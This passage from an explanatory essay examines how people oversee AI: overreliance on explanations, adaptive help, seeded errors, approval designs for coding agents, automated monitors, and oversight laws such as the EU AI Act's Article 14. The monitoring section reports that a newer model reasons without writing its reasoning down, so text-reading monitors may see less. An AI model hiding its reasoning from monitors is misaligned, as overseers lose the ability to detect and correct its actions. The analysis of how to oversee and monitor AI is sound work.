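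Berger and colleagues built the tree afterwards from decisions people had made alone, so the first person did not know that someone else might settle the case, and the second did not know there was a dispute. In practice, people would know their roles, and the first might make less effort while the second might take more care.

### When explanations help

The meal experiment also shows why an explanation may fail. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could have compared the list with the picture and seen that the main source of carbohydrate was missing. Hardly anyone who was shown the list from the start used it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine each one. People in the forcing groups saw the same explanations and found the right ingredient more often, so a design may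 need to give people a reason to read explanations as well as make them useful.

An explanation tends to reduce overreliance when readers can find mistakes more easily by comparing it with something they can see for themselves. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people supervising missions by uninhabited vehicles accepted or rejected automated advice. When the display was more transparent about the automation, they decided more accurately and quickly, and felt their workload was lower. The dermatology physicians who thought none of an answer's sources supported it nearly always kept their own correct answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) also cites work in which overreliance fell when explanations left a gap for the reader to fill, or contrasted the AI's choice with a plausible alternative.

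Explanations can increase overreliance when they sound equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. In a study of exercise advice, the explanations contained true facts about exercise even when they supported the wrong choice. Among people low in need for cognition, those who saw only these explanations learned more than those who also saw a recommendation, but they chose wrongly more often when the AI was wrong. They had apparently thought about what they read, so more thinking does not always protect people from a misleading argument.

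Berger and colleagues examined 16 kinds of explanation and found no clear overall improvement in how well people told right advice from wrong. Explanations also take effort to write and read, and a long one can take longer to check than the answer itself.

### Confidence displays and warnings about trust

Displaying the AI's confidence takes less effort. It could direct a developer to the few database changes that contain most of an agent's errors, provided the AI is less confident about those changes. In the meal experiment, a confidence percentage appeared only when the AI was unsure of its suggestion, but people who saw it did not do measurably better than those who saw only the explanation. The radiologists in an earlier study became less accurate when the AI gave uncertain predictions. A low percentage can prompt people to look again, but they still have to find the answer themselves.

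Feedback about trust is less specific still. In the uninhabited-vehicle study, some participants received a message whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit of the more transparent display. This is one null result, but it fits the difference between sensitivity and bias. Such a message may make people more cautious in general, but it doesn't show them which advice is wrong. The chatbot prototype that warned people about overtrust would have the same weakness even if it estimated their trust accurately.

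### Help that adapts to the person

No single form of help suits every decision, so a program could choose which form to offer. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose exercises for fictitious patients, a task that Harvard's engineering school describes as modelled on real health-care data. The program could show a recommendation with an explanation, only an explanation, a button to request help, or nothing.

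142 people received these four kinds of help more or less at random. The program learned from their answers which kind led to the most correct decisions, depending on factors such as the person's need for cognition and knowledge of the topic. The researchers then tested the program in two experiments with 316 and 964 people.

In both experiments, people who received help that the program had chosen to improve accuracy did better than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the second, they also did better than people who always saw only explanations and people who received help at random. Some did better than the AI alone. In the larger experiment, for example, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time with the chosen help, compared with 73% for the AI.

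*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the gain to when the program showed advice. It usually showed a recommendation or an explanation when the AI was right and often showed nothing when the AI was wrong. This reduced overreliance by withholding bad advice, so people did not have to become better at judging it. A working system can do this only as well as it can predict its own mistakes, and if it could predict them perfectly, its developers could correct them instead.

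The program adapted usefully to people low in need for cognition by sometimes showing them the help button, rather than no help, when the AI was wrong. They clicked it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so the button was nearly as good as no help. But the people least inclined to click would also miss good advice, which is a weakness of on-demand help.

The researchers also trained a version to help people learn the task, which should matter to employers who want staff to judge well without the AI. In the smaller experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with that version than with the one trained for accuracy, but there was no such difference in the larger experiment. Adaptive help also requires an employer to gather data on many decisions with known answers and to test its staff's personalities, which they may object to.

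None of these designs transfers easily to a coding agent's permission prompts. The program can withhold its advice because the person can still see the question, but a developer has to see the agent's command to approve it.

### Seeding errors in routine work

Seeded errors can keep people checking and also measure how much they catch. In airport baggage screening, the established example, threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the item, a message tells her that it was not real, and the bag can proceed. If she misses it, the software tells her so. It records both outcomes, so supervisors can see who needs more training.

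Planting known errors in the material people review addresses one cause of missed errors, which is that people seldom find out what they have missed. In a life-support simulation, people who had discovered an early failure were much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed gives them a similar experience without any harm.

The second is that real errors are rare. Signal detection theory predicts that a reviewer with a d′ of 3 who sets her cutoff to make as few mistakes as possible will miss 79% of errors when one output in 1,000 is wrong. If seeding raises the total to one in 50 and she adjusts her cutoff to that rate, she will miss 42% and wrongly reject about three more good outputs per 1,000. A real reviewer may not adjust so precisely.

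Whether she makes the effort also depends on what happens to her when she misses an error. Suppose one command in 100 is a seeded error, and a $2 check catches 80% of errors. If she considers only the seeded errors, the check is worthwhile when the consequences of missing one, such as lost pay, embarrassment or extra training, are worse for her than losing $250. For a 20-cent skim that catches 30% of errors, the threshold is about $67. An employer who plants errors but does nothing about the results may therefore see little change.

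Companies could safely plant test commands in coding agents' prompts by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic's experiment did. Someone would have to keep writing varied, convincing examples, because reviewers get practice only at spotting the kinds of error they see. If developers came to assume that every strange command was a test, they might take a real one less seriously.

### Steps, plans or interruptions

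An employer can also choose what people approve. The user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, and nearly lost the ones on the shared server, could have caught the mistake at three points. A plan might have listed the server's branches for deletion before any work began. The permission prompt showed the exact command. If the agent had worked without prompts while she watched, she might have stopped it as it moved from her machine to the server, but only if she was quick.

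| What the person does | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every step | A command that looks dangerous, before it runs | A wrong goal, or harm from several steps that each look harmless |
| Approves the plan | A misunderstood request, a bad assumption or a missing step | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and departures from it |
| Watches and can interrupt | Repeated failures, odd results or drift away from the task | Anything quick and irreversible, or anything that happens while she looks away |

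Requiring a person to approve every step gives them the most chances to stop an error, but it also demands the most attention. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more approval prompts. Fewer prompts might therefore help, but even early on, testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, which would be poor if approval were the only safeguard.

Requiring people to approve a system's work doesn't make them check it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami et al., 2026) describes an AI system for writing literature reviews that stops at fixed points until a researcher approves its work. After using it briefly, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The questionnaire didn't record what they actually did, but someone with that attitude could easily approve the work at every checkpoint without checking it.

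Plans are shorter and give people something to reason about, but a wrong plan can still look convincing. Ghosh and colleagues tested ways to make people examine plans. In their experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with help from an AI that produced both a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered neither.

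The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their opinions were again a poor guide to what worked. Asking both sets may have been no better or even worse. Before a clean-up, a coding agent could ask whether the developer meant to include branches that other people use. But the writing tasks involved no commands, so it is unclear whether such questions would prevent damage.

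Relying on people to interrupt a system takes the least effort while all goes well. It suits work that people can undo, such as edits to a file with a saved earlier version. But it depends on sustained attention, which fades when little happens. Experienced users of Anthropic's agent interrupt more often than new ones, but users can interrupt only while they are watching.

The three designs can be combined. A developer might approve the plan, let the agent carry out reversible steps while she watches or does other work, and separately approve each irreversible step. If a session has 100 commands, three of them irreversible, and each check costs $2, checking only those three costs $6 instead of $200. This makes sense only if the software can recognise irreversible steps. A harmless-looking script may delete a database, so the software's labelling of steps would need testing like any other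 check.

### Handing routine review to a monitor

Giving the remaining prompts to an automated monitor makes sense because Anthropic's checker caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and it did not get worse over a session. Once the checker has passed a command, having the developer review it too adds far too little to justify her time.

Airports are considering something similar. In June 2026, the screening-software company SeeTrue (2026) announced that the US Transportation Security Administration had demonstrated its "Image on Alarm Only" system at Nashville's airport. A screener looks at a bag's image only if the software raises an alarm. Threats then make up a larger share of the images she sees, which should help her find them. But her detection rate (d₂′) is zero for bags she never sees, so every threat the software misses gets through.

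Checking a random sample of the unflagged cases would partly fix this problem. Suppose a company's monitor passes 1,000 commands a day and a developer carefully examines a random 20 of them. After 15 working days, she has examined 300. If she has found no errors and would have recognised any, the error rate among passed commands is probably below 1%. This limit is too loose to rule out rare disasters, but the checks would show if the monitor had become much worse. At $2 per check, they cost $40 a day.

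The main objection, from Bainbridge, is that people lose the practice and the knowledge of the current situation that they need to take over. Some evidence supports the loss of practice. In the life-support study, students whose aid carried out the repairs later kept the oxygen slightly less steady by hand. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on GPS learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately. Not knowing the current situation would matter most for a developer whose agent returns to manual approval after the checker has blocked several actions, because she must then judge an unusual case without having followed the session.

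This objection is a stronger argument against delegating all the work than against delegating approval of routine prompts. People who approve commands by reflex get little practice at judging them and learn little about the program. They would probably learn more by carefully reviewing a small sample, or by writing some of the code themselves, which resembles the short period of manual control that Bainbridge recommended for every shift. Both take time that the agent was supposed to save.

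Monitoring can also become less effective as the monitored systems change. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes how monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. It cautions that many of the techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could stop working well as AI develops.

Many monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so a person or program that reads the text may see less of what led to an action. OpenAI has reported a similar decline between two of its own models. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's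 internal activity directly.

Warnings like these help people decide how much to rely on a check. A team that knows its text-reading monitors may miss more in a newer model has less reason to relax when they raise no alarm. Knowing the monitors' detection rate for each kind of misbehaviour would help more, much as a published verification boundary shows a reviewer which parts of a program she still needs to check. Giving each monitor its own name or voice would be a poor substitute for those rates, since four voices did not help the students in the smart-home study tell good rooms from bad.

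## What do laws require of human overseers, and can people meet the requirement?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI that works as a safety component in certain products. A coding agent that writes ordinary software would usually not be classed as high-risk.

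### What Article 14 requires

The official text of the oversight rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*, is mainly about design. A system's provider, the company that develops it, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
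- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

Another article obliges the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A provider would meet the duty about automation bias better with a training exercise in which overseers miss a planted error than with a paragraph in the manual, which would probably achieve little. In the life-support simulation, experiencing a failure made students more careful than a warning alone did. Article 14 doesn't require such an exercise, but it does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", which gives regulators grounds to ask for more than a warning.

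None of these duties yet applied in early December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were not ready.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
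| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Earlier systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

A private employer could therefore keep an older hiring tool for years without meeting Article 14. McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody says exactly how companies should comply or how anyone will enforce the rules. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Article 14, which may partly answer that complaint.

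### Human review in American government

Montana's 2025 law is much shorter. The Montana Code Annotated's *2-21-104. Required review* (2025) requires a person to review any AI recommendation or decision for the government that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges, and the reviewer must be able to reject or modify it. *2-21-101. Definitions* (2025) requires the reviewer to be a state officer or public employee with "reasonable training" in the uses and limits of AI. An official who spends five seconds on each case could arguably satisfy both provisions, since neither mentions how long she must spend, what evidence she must examine or how many mistakes she must catch.

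Federal agencies must meet more requirements. In 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, training and assessment for operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes such safeguards as conditions that agencies must meet before they can use AI, under both the Biden and the Trump administrations.

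Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that compliance varied. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. That may have been fair for general office assistants, but it took less work than complying. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

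Human review can exempt a system from the safeguards. In August 2026, the government's personnel agency, OPM, applied the high-impact standard to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, an AI tool that summarises applications is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the tool is high-impact and the safeguards apply.

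OPM is right that these are different activities, but the exemption depends on officials doing the slower one. Suppose 600 people apply for a job and each application takes five minutes to read, for a total of 50 hours. An official who instead spends one minute on each AI summary saves 40 hours but skips the independent review that justified the exemption. Agencies must document why a tool isn't high-impact, but a description of the intended workflow doesn't show what officials do when they are busy.

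The European Commission took the opposite approach in draft guidelines published in May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. An employer therefore can't avoid the other requirements by claiming that its staff check carefully.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Some banned decisions made solely by an algorithm, some required that officials be free to override it, and some required their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of these policies expect oversight that people can't provide. Officials follow bad advice, override good advice and get little reliable help from explanations.

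He also concludes from this that the policies do harm. A promise of human review makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say.

The evidence supports much of the first claim, though "unable" is too strong. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but the dermatology physicians usually kept a right answer when given wrong advice. People can catch errors under some conditions, but Montana's law doesn't ensure those conditions.

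Green's second claim is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the policy. An agency that couldn't promise human review might have dropped a bad algorithm, improved it or used it anyway. OPM's exemption fits his account well, since it lets human review replace other safeguards. Article 14 fits it less well, because the Act requires oversight in addition to other safeguards, such as accuracy and data quality requirements.

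Human review also lets people supply information the system lacked, a purpose that detection rates don't measure. Someone who loses a benefit can tell an official about a fact missing from her file, which checking the algorithm's output would not have revealed. That is a good reason to have appeals, but appeals don't help people who never file one.

### Making tested oversight a condition of use

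Legislators could require agencies to prove that people can catch errors, rather than write laws that assume it. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but it takes an experiment to show whether anyone would press it in time.

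*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. A test on the first day of training could greatly overstate their ability.

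Suppose a law required an agency's reviewers to catch at least 80% of a certain kind of error. To be 95% confident that they do, the agency would need them to catch at least 87 of 100 planted errors, because reviewers whose true rate was exactly 80% would do that well less than 5% of the time. The law would also have to limit how many sound decisions reviewers overturn, because otherwise reviewers who rejected everything would pass.

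Such a test works for decisions that have a right answer, like a benefit calculation or an identity match. It works less well for a ranking of job applicants, because nobody knows for certain who would have been the best hire. A regulator could still plant factual errors in the applicants' records, but catching those wouldn't show that the official judges merit well.

If reviewers fail, the agency should have to change the work or stop using the system. OMB already requires agencies to stop high-impact uses that lack its safeguards, but the April deadline suggests that enforcement would be the harder part.

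### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the unfairness Green describes a "moral crumple zone". In her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she writes that a person in a complex automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system malfunctions. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

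The Tempe crash is a partial example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, since an attentive operator would have had time to start reacting. But Uber had removed or neglected several other safeguards, so she may also have carried blame that belonged to others.

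If overseers bore no responsibility for losses, they would have little reason to check the system. Responsibility is fairer when it covers only what the overseer could control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, review "meaningful human control", an idea that came out of debates about autonomous weapons. It requires that people understand how a system makes decisions and can intervene effectively, and that responsibility for outcomes is traceable.

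A "reject" button therefore gives overseers authority only if the rejection takes effect and they do not suffer for using the button reasonably. A benefits officer whose manager counts every override against her has the legal power to disagree with the algorithm but good reason not to use it.

Article 14 covers authority and information but doesn't mention time, although a duty to give overseers the necessary support could be read to include it. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Suppose a senior engineer receives 60 changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, so she can review only 24 in eight hours. If she approves all 60 and one of the 36 she didn't have time to review properly fails, she is the recorded approver, but whoever set her workload is largely responsible.

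Tight budgets are often the reason for such workloads. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, says that government no longer has the resources to keep a person in the loop. He would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and good risk management. His approach is more honest than naming an overseer who has no time to oversee, but someone still has to be accountable for what the agents do.

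An overseer needs the evidence behind a case as well as the AI's conclusion. To choose what to check, she also needs to know which kinds of error the system makes and which of those other safeguards cover.

Even with all of this, one missed error says little about whether she was careless. Suppose 80% of reviewers are careful and miss 40% of errors of a certain kind, and the other 20% are careless and miss 95%. If a reviewer misses one, the chance that she is careless is

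(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 37%.

The reviewer is more likely to be careful than careless. If she misses three out of three unrelated errors, the chance that she is careless rises to about 77%. Measuring detection rates therefore lets an employer tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one. Employers that investigate only after a disaster will often blame the wrong person.

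### Two people, separately

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule can be waived for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the waiver could remove the second check where people need it most.

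A search through a large database tends to return faces that resemble the one in the photograph, so many false matches will be difficult for both people to spot. Suppose half the false matches are easy to spot, and a person working alone wrongly confirms 5% of them. The other half are close lookalikes, and she wrongly confirms 35% of those.

| Who checks | Easy cases confirmed | Lookalikes confirmed | All false matches confirmed |
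|---|---|---|---|
| One careful person | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Two careful people, judging separately | 0.25% | 12.25% | 6.3% |
| Two people, each less careful because of the other | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| One less careful person, then a colleague who always agrees | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the average rates would predict 4%, so the lookalikes alone make the pair's error rate higher than predicted. If social loafing doubles each person's error rate on easy cases and raises it to 50% on lookalikes, two people still do better than one. They do worse than one in the last row, where the first person relies on the second and the second defers to the first. A second check also leads to more true matches being rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of them, the pair rejects 19%.

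Article 14 doesn't define "separately". For the rule to work, each person must at least record a decision before learning the other's, because knowing the first decision could influence the second.

The two people should also judge each match independently of the system. If both see that the system is 98% confident, both become more likely to make the same mistake. The software could show each of them the new photograph beside several similar faces from the database, without marking the system's choice, and let them pick one or none. This would take longer, but a person who picked wrongly would be less likely to make the same error as the system or her colleague.

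The expectation of individual feedback kept pairs checking in the Berlin experiments. Working in separate rooms doesn't prevent loafing. The Act goes some way towards individual feedback by requiring the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result. But a log of names shows only who pressed "confirm". To give useful feedback, an employer would have to plant some false matches and tell each person which ones she had confirmed.
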